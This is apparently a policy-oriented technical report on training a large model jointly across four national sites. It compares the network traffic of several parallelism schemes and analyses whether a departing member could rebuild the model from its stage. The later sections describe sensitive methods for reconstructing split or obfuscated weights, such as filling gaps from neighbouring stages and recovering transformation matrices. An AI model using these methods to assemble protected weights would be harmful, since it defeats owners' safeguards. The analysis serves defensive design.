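Kale and colleagues also simulated training a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps. Training needed 471.5 Gbit/s with data parallelism, 1.4 Gbit/s with Streaming DiLoCo when each fragment had one step to arrive, and 0.4 Gbit/s when each had a whole round. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as the example's.

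An alliance would still want a faster link than the average rate requires, because a site that has been offline must download the current model before it can rejoin. The weights and Adam's two running averages come to 4.8 terabits, which would take over two hours to download at 0.6 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo gives a returning site one full cycle of exchanges to catch up. To meet that limit, a site in the example would need another 4.8 Gbit/s.

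### A split by layers

If each site holds 20 consecutive layers, every token's activations cross each of the three boundaries once, and gradients of the same size return. The traffic in each direction is

R · d · b = 419,000 × 10,240 × 16 ≈ 69 Gbit/s.

Each of the two middle sites has two boundaries, so it sends about 137 Gbit/s in total. Pluralis's hundredfold compression would reduce the traffic at each boundary to 0.7 Gbit/s in each direction.

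The distance between sites slows the pipeline only slightly. A microbatch spends 0.3 seconds in transit to the last site and back. If the sites always have other microbatches to work on, this adds 0.3 seconds to each 10-second step, or 3 percent. The first site must meanwhile store activations for the 126,000 tokens that it would otherwise have finished. Hoang and colleagues estimate that a layer stores about ten values per token for each unit of width. For 20 layers, that comes to about 515 gigabytes, or 3.2 gigabytes on each of the site's 160 GPUs, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100.

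National sites would also avoid the largest item in Agora's bandwidth budget, which is averaging copies of the same stage, because each government could do that inside one building. Before the Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might need up to 186 megabits per second. About 40 of that was for compressed activations and gradients, and the rest was for averaging.

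### Splits within each layer

Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, or 320 for the whole model, and each one covers the activations of every token. Each site sends

2(N − 1)/N · 4L · R · d · b = 1.5 × 320 × 69 Gbit/s ≈ 33 Tbit/s.

If every pair of sites has a direct link, an all-reduce takes one round trip, in which each site adds up a quarter of the values and returns the sums to the others. The 320 round trips must happen one after another, so each microbatch spends 32 seconds waiting. All the microbatches in a step could wait at the same time, but the step would still take at least 32 seconds instead of 10.

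For a mixture-of-experts variant, suppose each layer has 64 experts in place of its feed-forward block. Each expert is a quarter of the size of the original block, and the router picks four for each token. The arithmetic per token stays almost the same, but the model grows to 1.1 trillion weights. With 16 experts at each site, a token's experts are at about two other sites on average (r = 2). Each of those sites adds four transfers per token, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shared among the four senders, the traffic per site is

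4 · (r / N) · L · R · d · b = 4 × (2/4) × 80 × 69 Gbit/s ≈ 11 Tbit/s.

The exchanges take 80 round trips in the forward pass and 80 in the backward pass, or 16 seconds in total. The sites would also need about 80 Gbit/s to average the gradients of the attention layers, which they all share.

If each site instead trained only with its own experts, as in FoMoE, the sites would exchange only the 34 billion weights in the attention layers. With 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each site would send 0.2 Gbit/s.

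### The schemes side by side

The table gives the calculated traffic for each scheme. To compare how far apart the sites can be, it also gives the longest round-trip time that would lengthen a 10-second step by no more than 10 percent, assuming that sites work on other microbatches while they wait.

| Scheme | Sent by each site | Longest round trip | Does each site lack the full weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
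| Data parallelism at every step | 240 Gbit/s | 1 second | No |
| DiLoCo, 100 steps, 4-bit updates | 0.6 Gbit/s | Several seconds or more | No |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | 69 Gbit/s each way per boundary | 0.3 seconds | Yes |
| Pipeline, compressed 100-fold | 0.7 Gbit/s each way per boundary | 0.3 seconds | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | 33 Tbit/s | 3 milliseconds | Yes |
| Experts at four sites, tokens exchanged | 11 Tbit/s | 6 milliseconds | Yes |
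| Experts at four sites, trained separately | 0.2 Gbit/s | Several seconds or more | Yes |

A delay of three milliseconds allows sites to be about 300 kilometres apart if the cable runs in a straight line. Tensor parallelism might therefore work between neighbouring cities but not between continents.

Sealed hardware would leave DiLoCo's traffic almost unchanged, since encrypted data takes up about as much space as unencrypted data. Secret sharing would need more bandwidth than any scheme in the table. Each site would send about 140 Tbit/s if traffic per token were the same as in Xie and colleagues' test, which used a model with less than 1 percent as many weights.

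### How the traffic grows

The formula for pipeline traffic, R · d · b, includes the number of tokens per second but not the number of weights. DiLoCo's formula has the number of weights and the time between exchanges in place of the number of tokens.

If the sites double their chips and process twice as many tokens in each 10-second step, pipeline traffic doubles to 137 Gbit/s at each boundary, while DiLoCo still needs 0.6 Gbit/s. At the original token count, switching to the mixture-of-experts variant gives each full copy 11 times as many weights. This raises DiLoCo's traffic to 6.6 Gbit/s, while pipeline traffic stays at 69 Gbit/s uncompressed or 0.7 Gbit/s compressed. Mixture-of-experts models therefore favour a split by layers.

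Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models need less bandwidth per unit of compute, which seems to conflict with traffic that grows with the size of a run. Both claims follow from the same formula. If C is the number of operations per second, then C = 6 · P · R. With P = 12 · L · d², the traffic at a boundary is

R · d · b = C · b / (72 · L · d).

For a fixed number of chips, C stays the same, and a wider or deeper model generates less traffic between sites. Doubling the example's width quadruples its weights, so the same chips process a quarter as many tokens per second. Each token requires sending twice as many values, so the traffic halves to 34 Gbit/s. Doubling the depth as well halves it again. Avraham and colleagues note that the benefit is greater when developers deepen existing stages than when they add new ones, so an alliance with a fixed number of sites would get the full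 benefit.

Developers normally use more chips for a larger model, though. Suppose they train a model ten times the size on ten times as many tokens in the same time, which takes 100 times the compute. If the model keeps the same proportions, its width grows by a factor of 2.15. The traffic at each boundary, which the link between two countries must carry, grows by a factor of 21.5, to about 1.5 Tbit/s. Traffic per chip falls to about a fifth of its previous level.

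DiLoCo's traffic would grow tenfold in the same case, to 6 Gbit/s, if the time between exchanges did not change. On a fixed number of chips, it would not grow, because a larger model takes longer to complete the same 100 steps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Its method kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time with 1 to 5 Gbit/s at every size, while data parallelism needed roughly 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s. The simulations ignored bandwidth limits inside each data centre.

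### A frontier-scale run

A frontier-scale version doubles both the depth and the width, to 160 layers and 20,480, which gives about 805 billion weights. Assuming each step processes 33.6 million tokens and takes 4 seconds, the run handles 8.4 million tokens per second. This would take about 102,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. In 140 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly as many as xAI used for Grok 4. The number of sites, the precision and the 100 steps between DiLoCo exchanges stay the same. The rows for experts again assume 64 experts per layer, which gives the model almost 9 trillion weights.

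| Scheme | Sent by each site | Increase over the first example | Longest round trip for a 10 percent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism at every step | 4.8 Tbit/s | 20 times | 0.4 seconds |
| DiLoCo, 100 steps, 4-bit updates | 12 Gbit/s | 20 times | Several seconds |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | 2.7 Tbit/s each way per boundary | 40 times | 0.13 seconds |
| Pipeline, compressed 100-fold | 27 Gbit/s each way per boundary | 40 times | 0.13 seconds |
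| Tensor parallelism | 2,600 Tbit/s | 80 times | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Experts at four sites, tokens exchanged | 880 Tbit/s | 80 times | 1.3 milliseconds |
| Experts at four sites, trained separately | 4 Gbit/s | 20 times | Several seconds |

The whole run uses 160 times as much compute, so the traffic per chip falls in every row. The uncompressed pipeline needs less than half of the 6 Tbit/s estimated by scaling up the *CrossPipe* simulation. That estimate was for a smaller model and scaled up the capacity of the simulated link rather than the traffic on it.

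Because the step is shorter, distance between sites slows the pipeline by a larger proportion. With 100-millisecond round trips, the 0.3 seconds in transit would add 7.5 percent to each step instead of 3 percent. The organisers could reduce this percentage by processing more tokens per step, as long as the larger batch still improved the model.

DiLoCo needs 12 Gbit/s partly because 100 steps now take only 400 seconds. If the sites exchanged every 1,000 seconds, as before, they would need only 4.8 Gbit/s, but each copy would drift for 250 steps between exchanges. For the model with 9 trillion weights, full copies would need about 130 Gbit/s with 100 steps between exchanges. A compressed pipeline, in which no site holds the complete weights, would need 27 Gbit/s and so would be cheaper to connect.

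### Links that could carry the traffic

INTELLECT-1's worldwide exchanges averaged at most 0.35 Gbit/s over the public internet. At that rate, sites could train the 100-billion-parameter example with DiLoCo only if they waited at least 170 steps between exchanges. Ordinary connections between cloud regions, at 1.4 to 5 Gbit/s, could carry either DiLoCo or a compressed pipeline. At frontier scale, the 25 Gbit/s link that Core Automation used over 14,500 kilometres could carry DiLoCo but would fall slightly short of the 27 Gbit/s that the compressed pipeline needs.

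Uncompressed pipelines need dedicated capacity on optical fibre. In Reddy's simulation, one wavelength on a 1,000-kilometre fibre carried about 830 Gbit/s with the usual safety margin. The example's pipeline would use about a twelfth of this in each direction. At frontier scale, each boundary would need four such wavelengths. Longer routes would need more wavelengths, because each carries less data over a longer fibre. The frontier-scale traffic of 2.7 Tbit/s would use just over 1 percent of the capacity of MAREA, the transatlantic cable.

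Even tensor parallelism would fit on the MAREA cable for the 100-billion-parameter model, since it would need 33 Tbit/s, about a sixth of the cable's capacity. If an alliance could afford to lease that much, each step would still take more than three times as long, because extra bandwidth wouldn't shorten the 320 round trips. At frontier scale, tensor parallelism would need 13 such cables for each site.

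### Which figures rest on real runs

All the traffic figures for the two model sizes are calculations. Some describe schemes that developers have already run between distant sites, and others have no such support:

| Scheme | Closest real test | Main differences from the 100-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism at every step | Nemotron-4 340B, two sites 1,000 kilometres apart | More than three times the weights, but a 21-millisecond round trip |
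| DiLoCo | Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion weights, with a different way of compressing updates |
| Pipeline, compressed | Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 8.6 billion weights and mostly short distances |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | Llama 2 with about 70 billion weights, three regions | 64 chips and only 120 kilometres of fibre |
| Tensor parallelism | None between distant sites | |
| Experts, tokens exchanged | Four machines that stood in for data centres | Slow links but no long distances |
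| Experts, trained separately | FoMoE's test model | 54 million weights |

The evidence is strongest for DiLoCo. It includes Covenant-72B and a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that Google's training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one place, and that each exchange finished within a single training step. Data parallelism on the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it hadn't reserved extra bandwidth, which a company planning a large run would do. Data parallelism can work well when the links are fast enough, as in NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn.

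For the compressed pipeline, the amount of traffic is closer to what has been tested than the size of the model is. The Pluralis-8B run sent two-fifths as much across each boundary as the example needs, but about 15 workers in each middle stage shared that load, and most had short round trips. Avraham and colleagues also tested a single stage with simulated round trips of 100 milliseconds and links of 200 megabits per second. As they added trainers, and therefore microbatches in progress, the workers waited less and less, until computing speed became the limit. This test supports the calculation that a pipeline can hide such delays, but it does not show whether a model with a width of 10,240 would learn as well with only about 102 shared directions.

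That question doesn't arise for the uncompressed pipeline, but its figures depend on combining results from separate tests of fast links and of long delays. None of those tests sent tens of gigabits per second between pipeline stages on different continents.

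## How much of the model a site can rebuild from its part

In a four-stage pipeline, each site holds a quarter of the layers, which can't process text by themselves. But a host could surround its layers with new ones and train the combination. Whether the split meets condition (d), that no site can rebuild the rest of the model with little compute, depends on how much training the host would save. Martic and colleagues measure this as the training needed when starting from the part, divided by the training needed from scratch.

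A government that leaves also keeps its chips. If it has a quarter of the run's computing power, the time it needs to rebuild the model is four times the ratio times the length of the original run. In the 140-day frontier-scale example, rebuilding would take 336 days at a ratio of 0.6 and 56 days at a ratio of 0.1. Three governments that left together would start with more of the model and more chips, and would need 19 days at a ratio of 0.1.

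Researchers have mostly studied a milder problem, in which a developer removes a minority of a model's layers to make it cheaper to run. Their results are most relevant to three sites that together lack only the fourth stage, and much less relevant to a single site that lacks the other three.

### Models with layers removed

By 2024, several teams had found that models kept over 80 percent of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20 to 25 percent of their layers. Larger models seem to tolerate more. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B kept 95 percent of its average score with 20 percent of its layers removed, and 91 percent with 30 percent removed.

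Much of the damage from removing layers does not show up in multiple-choice scores. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model, after pruning with the SLEB method. On ordinary web text it was 13 with three layers removed, 16 with six, 21 with nine and 44 with twelve.

In these tests, the developers chose the layers whose removal would do the least harm. A site in a pipeline can't choose which layers it lacks, and layers differ greatly in how much the model depends on them. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports removing each of the 30 layers of a 135-million-parameter model in turn. Removing some layers did no harm, while removing the most important one made perplexity more than 600 times as high. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, repeated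 the exercise on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing certain single layers ruined performance in mathematics and coding but barely affected summarisation, and the position of those layers differed between models. The organisers of a run therefore couldn't know in advance which stage would be the hardest to do without.

### Retraining after removal

Training can repair part of the damage from removing a layer, but the damage itself doesn't show how much. In a test on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that a small adapter trained on only about 26,000 tokens recovered 60 percent of the damage from one missing layer and 48 percent from three.

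Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, as if one site of four were missing, and retrained the rest on a single GPU. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 91 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tests that require it to write out a solution. The gap remained when they retrained all the weights they had kept on the type of problem in the test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent.

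A group of governments would do better than this, because it could do far more training and would replace the missing layers with new ones instead of leaving the model shallower. Shrestha and colleagues caution that their results don't show that recovery is impossible.

They also examined a public model that had lost half its layers, as if two of four sites were missing. Its developers had retrained it on about 94 billion tokens, using the intact Llama 3.1 8B as its teacher. After some further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score, and about a third of the intact model's score on a coding test. The developers reported better results after several more stages of fine-tuning. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so the retraining used less than 1 percent as much text. The result is weak evidence that splitting a model protects it,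 because two governments that left together could afford at least a tenth of the original training.

### Filling the gap from neighbouring stages

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, tested what happens when a pipeline loses a whole stage during training and has no checkpoint of it. Their method, CheckFree, fills the missing stage i with a weighted average of its two neighbours:

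W(i) = (ω(i−1) · W(i−1) + ω(i+1) · W(i+1)) / (ω(i−1) + ω(i+1)).

Here W is a stage's weights and ω is the squared size of its latest gradient, so the neighbour that has converged less counts for more in the average. Training then continues at a slightly higher learning rate. The average is a far better starting point than random weights, probably because neighbouring layers do partly similar work.

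The team trained a 500-million-parameter model in six stages and simulated random failures of the middle ones. Their training times imply that the model needed 10,000 steps to reach a target loss without failures, and 14,500 steps with a 5 percent chance of failure per hour. The second run would have had about 18 failures, so each failure added roughly 250 steps, or 2.5 percent of the failure-free run. That figure would be lower if the 5 percent applied to each stage separately. With a 16 percent failure rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.6, compared with 16.1 without failures.

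At a ratio of 2.5 percent, three governments could rebuild a missing middle stage of the frontier-scale model in about five days. The true figure is probably higher, because the average includes failures early in training, when a stage had learned little, and because each government holds a quarter of the model, while the tests removed only a sixth. The test models were also tiny. Even so, an alliance should assume that any three of its four members could rebuild a missing middle stage with a small fraction of the original training compute.

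The same technique would help an alliance survive a withdrawal, because if one member left with its stage, the others could replace that stage and continue. This benefit is hard to separate from the risk that three of four members could use the technique to break away and continue without the fourth.

CheckFree doesn't work for the first or last stage, which each have only one neighbour and do more specialised work. It also fails when two consecutive stages are missing, as they always are for a site that holds one stage of a four-stage pipeline. A variant called CheckFree+ protects the end stages by swapping the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half of the microbatches. The stages in each pair learn to do each other's work, and their weights become similar. An alliance should avoid this variant, because it would give the second site something close to a copy of the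 first site's stage.

### Learning from the complete model

Many recovery methods depend on the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues retrained their pruned models on answers the intact model had written. Llama's multiple-choice results were 26 percentage points higher than when they used the answers in a public dataset. This method requires only text, so a former member could use it if it had saved enough of the joint model's answers.

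Sites in a pipeline also see activations. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a removed block of layers with a single matrix, calculated from the activations that enter and leave the block on a small sample of text. This normally requires the whole model, but in a pipeline, the site before a missing stage has the activations that entered it, and the site after has those that came out. Together, the two sites could calculate such a matrix or train a full replacement stage to imitate the original.

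With Pluralis's compression, a single site might manage something similar, because every site can read the training text. The third site in a pipeline has the text that entered the first two stages and the activations that came out, so it could train new layers to reproduce those activations. It could do the same for the last stage, using the activations it sent and the text the model had to predict. The records would be easy to store, since 10 billion tokens at Agora's 51 numbers per token take up about 2 terabytes. In an uncompressed pipeline, only the first and last sites need the text, so the middle sites would lack half of this information.

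None of the pruning experiments measures how much training these records would save, so the ratio for a single site could be well below what the missing three-quarters of the layers suggest. An alliance would need to test this before relying on condition (d).

### Missing experts

Mixture-of-experts models can lose a larger share of their weights. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from models with up to a trillion parameters. Two of the largest models lost at most 2 percent of their accuracy in writing code.

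Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, shows where the loss goes. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after he kept the experts that matter most for coding:

| Experts kept | HumanEval+ (coding) | MBPP+ (coding) | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| Half | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.0 |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.9 |

Light fine-tuning recovered about half of the loss from the heavier pruning. Losses on general tests can also be modest if the experts are chosen with those tests in mind. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that a similar model's average accuracy fell from 68.2 to 64.3 percent when half its experts were removed. In *Exploiting the Experts* (2025), a small study of Mixtral-8x7B, Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues kept only the best two of eight experts, and accuracy on language-understanding tasks fell from 86.1 to 78.9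 percent.

A site with an arbitrary quarter of the experts would start from a worse position, since both models Jha tested collapsed when he kept experts at random. A few experts can also be indispensable. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing three others changed it very little.

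These limits don't apply to FoMoE, in which each site already trains a working partial model.

### Collecting parts over time

A party doesn't have to rebuild a stage that it can copy. Someone who runs many nodes, or who leaves and rejoins under new names, may receive different stages at different dates, as contributors to Pluralis-8B could have done. Suppose this party controls a share p of all nodes, the model has S stages with R copies each, and the organisers reassign nodes at random n times. Long and colleagues give the chance that the party has held every stage as

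[1 − (1 − p)^(R·n)]^S.

If a model is split into seven stages with ten copies of each, a site that controls 1 percent of the nodes has a 4 percent chance of having held every stage after ten reassignments, and a 95 percent chance after fifty.

An alliance can prevent this by keeping each government on one stage permanently. Theft poses a similar risk. A spy might copy one stage in March and another in June, and late in a run the two copies would be nearly compatible.

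### Unextractable Protocol Models

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models, presented at NeurIPS 2025, to make such copies useless. Their company, Pluralis Research, plans to pay contributors from the income a model earns, which would be difficult if a contributor could take the model and run it elsewhere.

From time to time, the two stages at a boundary replace their adjoining matrices A and B with A · T and T⁻¹ · B, then delete the random matrix T. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), B has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), and T is a rotation:

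T has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6)

T⁻¹ has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The table shows what happens to the input (1, 1) before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First stage's matrix | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (−1, 2), (1, 3) |
| Activations sent for the input (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Second stage's matrix | (1, 3), (2, 1) | (−1, 1), (2, 3) |
| Output | (10, 15) | (10, 15) |

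The output stays the same, although both matrices and the activations sent between them have changed. But someone who combined the old first stage with the new second stage would multiply (4, 3) by the new matrix and get the wrong output, (2, 13).

In a transformer, the stages must also transform the residual stream, so Long and colleagues add matrices to every layer. These matrices depend on the transformations at both of a stage's boundaries, so a collector can't repair one boundary at a time and needs all the stages from almost the same moment. In the example with seven stages and fifty reassignments, if T changes at every reassignment, the chance of collecting a usable set falls from 95 percent to about 0.4 percent.

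#### Tests and overheads

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 successive transformations to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. In 16-bit arithmetic, accumulated rounding errors made the models unusable unless the software kept a more precise copy on disk and transformed that instead. Applying a new transformation every 30 seconds slowed the finished model by about 3 percent, added 0.1 percent to its network traffic and increased its GPU memory use by 10 percent.

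Training with rotations took 1.6 percent more time and less than 1 percent more memory. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost the same loss with and without rotations (3.17 compared with 3.16 for the largest). Matrices that also stretched the activations were less reliable, and moderate stretching raised the largest model's loss to 4.48.

To test an attack, the team stitched together parts of Llama 3.2 1B from different moments. The stitched model had a perplexity above 60,000, no better than a model with random weights. Fine-tuning it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80 percent.

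#### Reasons to expect a lower cost

The 60 percent figure probably overstates the protection for an alliance with four sites. The test treated every layer as a separate stage, which broke all 15 boundaries between the model's 16 layers, while a four-way split would break only three. An attacker could also keep the collected weights fixed and train only the three missing matrices, which in this model would contain about 13 million numbers, or 1 percent of its weights.

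An attacker may not need any training if the same text passes through the model before and after a transformation. In the worked example, the activations (4, 3) became (0, 5), and a second such pair would be enough to calculate T. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because training text rarely repeats. However, an alliance that regularly tested its model on the same questions could give an attacker such pairs, so it would need new questions after each transformation.

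Permanent members also learn more than short-term volunteers. Each T passes between two neighbouring sites, and the method relies on both to delete it. A government that secretly kept every T from its boundaries could fit its stage to a stolen copy of a neighbour's stage from any date.

Combining the method with Pluralis's compression could create another weakness. A site reconstructs compressed activations by adding back fixed embeddings that every site knows. If the site also held those embeddings in transformed form, it could compare the two versions and work out all the transformations so far.

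In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) defeated several published schemes that disguise the weights of models on users' devices by shuffling, rescaling or masking them. Their attack relied on the public model that the protected one was built from, so it doesn't directly apply to a jointly trained model. It is still a reason to have independent researchers try to break Unextractable Protocol Models before a government depends on them.

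### How many sites must join

No transformation can stop parties from rebuilding the model if they pool their parts at the same moment, because those parts have to fit together for the model to work. Long and colleagues assume that attackers control only a small share of the nodes and never hold every stage at once, but in an alliance the possible attackers are the members, who together hold every stage.

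If four sites hold one stage each, all four must join to assemble the exact model. But then the run stops whenever one of them withdraws. Keeping each stage at more than one site solves this problem and makes collusion easier:

| Sites that hold each stage | Part of the model at each site | Withdrawals the run can survive | Smallest group with all four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 4 sites |
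| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 sites |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 2 sites |

With two copies of each stage, for example, site 1 might hold stages 1 and 2, site 2 stages 2 and 3, site 3 stages 3 and 4, and site 4 stages 4 and 1. Sites 1 and 3 then together hold the whole model, and so do sites 2 and 4. The other four pairs each lack one stage.

A group of sites lacks a stage only if every site that holds it is outside the group. If r of N sites hold each stage, any N − r + 1 sites together hold the whole model. With four sites and two copies of each stage, any three sites can rebuild the model, so no arrangement can require all four. To ensure that no two sites can rebuild it, the organisers would need at least six stages, one for each possible pair of sites. With six stages, each site would hold three, and any two sites together would hold five of the six.

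Rebuilding the model takes fewer sites than assembling it exactly. Three sites with one stage each lack only the fourth stage, and two sites in the six-stage arrangement lack only a sixth of the layers. If CheckFree's results carry over to large models, filling either gap would take little compute unless it was at one end of the model.

Spare copies can also stay unreadable until the alliance needs them. Each government could split a spare copy of its stage into three secret shares and give one to each of the other members. If that government withdrew, the other three could restore its stage by combining their shares, but two shares would not be enough. Any three of the four members could therefore assemble the model, in line with Forethought's two-thirds rule, while each site would hold only a quarter of the layers in readable form.

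## Checkpoints, reinforcement learning and use of the finished model

After pre-training, developers test a model, train it further with reinforcement learning and run it for users. They also save checkpoints throughout, and normally do all this with the complete weights in one place. An alliance could save checkpoints without assembling the model. It could also test, train and run the model while it was divided, but text generation would be slow because each token would require sending data between countries.

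### Checkpoints in separate parts

Instead of saving every stage to one store, as Pluralis did, governments could each save their own stage under their own key:

1. All sites agree to save at the same training steps, for example every 500th.
2. Each site copies its weights and optimizer state and encrypts the copy with a new key.
3. It keeps the encrypted file and sends a duplicate to every other member.
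4. It splits the key into secret shares and gives one to each of the other members.

In the frontier-scale example with 805 billion weights, each site's file would be about 1.2 terabytes, while the key is a few dozen bytes. Splitting the key into shares is therefore much easier than splitting a spare copy of the stage. If each checkpoint has a new key, opening one checkpoint in an emergency would not expose the others.

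After a failure, the affected site would reload its stage and the others would return to the same step. If the alliance used the repeated transformations that Long and colleagues propose, a restored stage would work only with stages saved between the same two transformations. One site's failure would set back all four, unless that site had another working copy of its stage.

Multiple-choice tests and measurements of the loss would be easy to run on a divided model, because the sites can process thousands of texts at once, as they do in training. Tests in which the model writes out a solution would be much slower.

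Debugging would also be harder. Engineers usually load a checkpoint in one place, inspect any layer they like and rerun the steps before a fault. In a split run, each site could report summary figures for its own layers, such as gradient size, but a rerun would need all four sites. Members could also look for faults in a small practice model that each held in full. This would probably catch only some faults, judging by the problems reported in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a reinforcement-learning run with a 32-billion-parameter model. A tool for speeding up GPU code made training collapse at every model size, so a small model would have exposed that problem. But steadily growing gradients made both 32-billion-parameter models tried unstable, while smaller models remained stable.

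### Writing answers one token at a time

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training update makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely. This update is as easy to split across sites as pre-training, because the answers are already finished and the sites can process all their tokens at once.

Generating the answers is the difficult part, because the model must choose each token before starting the next. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) notes that a split model needs the same number of exchanges to train on a text whatever its length, but needs that many for every token it generates. Generation also takes most of the computation. In INTELLECT-2, it used about 4.5 times as much as the model updates.

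Suppose four sites form a ring, and each hop from one site to the next takes 50 milliseconds, the minimum for 10,000 kilometres of fibre. Activations travel from site 1 to sites 2, 3 and 4. Site 4 chooses the token and sends it back to site 1, which can then start on the next one. Each token takes

4 × 50 = 200 milliseconds,

so the model writes at most five tokens per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens, the longest target length in INTELLECT-2, takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, before counting any computation. An answer ten times as long would take five and a half hours. Faster chips wouldn't lower these figures. By comparison, Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) estimates that a single H100 could write up to 121 tokens per second with a 13-billion-parameter model.

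#### The memory needed for many answers

The sites can work on other answers while a token is in transit, so the delay doesn't have to reduce total output. The number of unfinished answers they need is

tokens per second × seconds per token.

The ring would need to have 4,000 answers in progress to write 20,000 tokens per second. The same chips in one building would need only 500 answers in progress if they could add a token to each one every 25 milliseconds.

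Every unfinished answer takes up memory. For each token so far, the attention part of each layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At two bytes per number, Prime Intellect gives the memory per token as

2 · 2 · H · K · L bytes,

where L is the number of layers, K is the number of key-value pairs that each layer stores per token, and H is the length of each key or value.

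The 101-billion-weight model used to compare bandwidth has 80 layers. If each layer stores 80 pairs of key and value vectors per token, each vector 128 numbers long, the keys and values for a 10,000-token answer take up 33 gigabytes. Four thousand such answers would need 131 terabytes, or about 205 gigabytes for each of the run's 640 H100s, which have only 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many newer models share keys and values among attention heads. With 8 pairs per layer, the total falls to 13 terabytes, or about 20 gigabytes per GPU. Starting the answers at different times would roughly halve these figures, since most would be unfinished at any moment.

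With enough memory, the total output would therefore stay the same, but each answer would still take 33 minutes. Training may have changed the model in that time, so the answer would come from an older version. Jaghouar and colleagues trained on answers from a model two steps old and suggest that four or five steps might also work. After each new version reached the contributors, they needed 22 to 29 minutes to collect enough checked answers, so 33-minute answers would have slowed their run but not prevented it.

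### Current systems send out the complete weights

INTELLECT-2 avoided the delay by giving the whole model to every contributor who wrote answers. These contributors were spread around the world, while a trusted cluster computed the updates. The cluster sent each new version through relay servers in pieces, but only to speed up the download. Every contributor reassembled the complete 62-gigabyte file and checked that it was correct. The download took an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. The relays kept the last five versions, and the machines that checked contributors' work also needed the full model.

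Any contributor could therefore have kept the model. That didn't matter for INTELLECT-2, which started from a public model, QwQ-32B, and ended with another.

Pluralis also gave out the full weights in a reinforcement-learning experiment in 2026, although it had designed Agora to keep them from contributors. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi reports that 14 Macs in four countries generated answers with a model of 8.3 billion parameters, while one B200 GPU did the training. The model's accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 29 to 63 percent. Each Mac first downloaded a 9-gigabyte snapshot of the whole model, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. After that, it received only the weights whose rounded values had changed, typically 82 megabytes per version. Miahi acknowledges that "each Mac still holds the whole model" and says the next step is to add Agora's split training and Long and colleagues'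 transformations.

The same experiment shows how sensitive reinforcement learning can be to delay. The trainer released a new version of the model about every ten minutes and rejected answers from versions more than three behind, so an answer that took 33 minutes would usually have arrived too late. Miahi also limited how many answers each Mac wrote at once, because going from 64 to 128 increased the time per batch from about 8 minutes to 16 without producing more finished answers per hour.

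Other recent systems follow the same pattern. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a coordinating program passes updated weights from the trainer to the machines that write answers. Outside machines on the grail platform also work from the current checkpoint, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). *AReaL-DTE* (2026) treats installing each new version of the weights as a regular part of reinforcement learning.

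Researchers have tried to make these transfers smaller, not to withhold part of the model. *Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) reduced the traffic for a small adapter to 1.6 percent by sending compressed gradients instead of weights. Each machine uses these gradients to repeat the trainer's update, so it needs the adapter's optimizer state as well as the whole model. A member that left would then have even more of what it needed to continue training.

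### Measured speeds of split models

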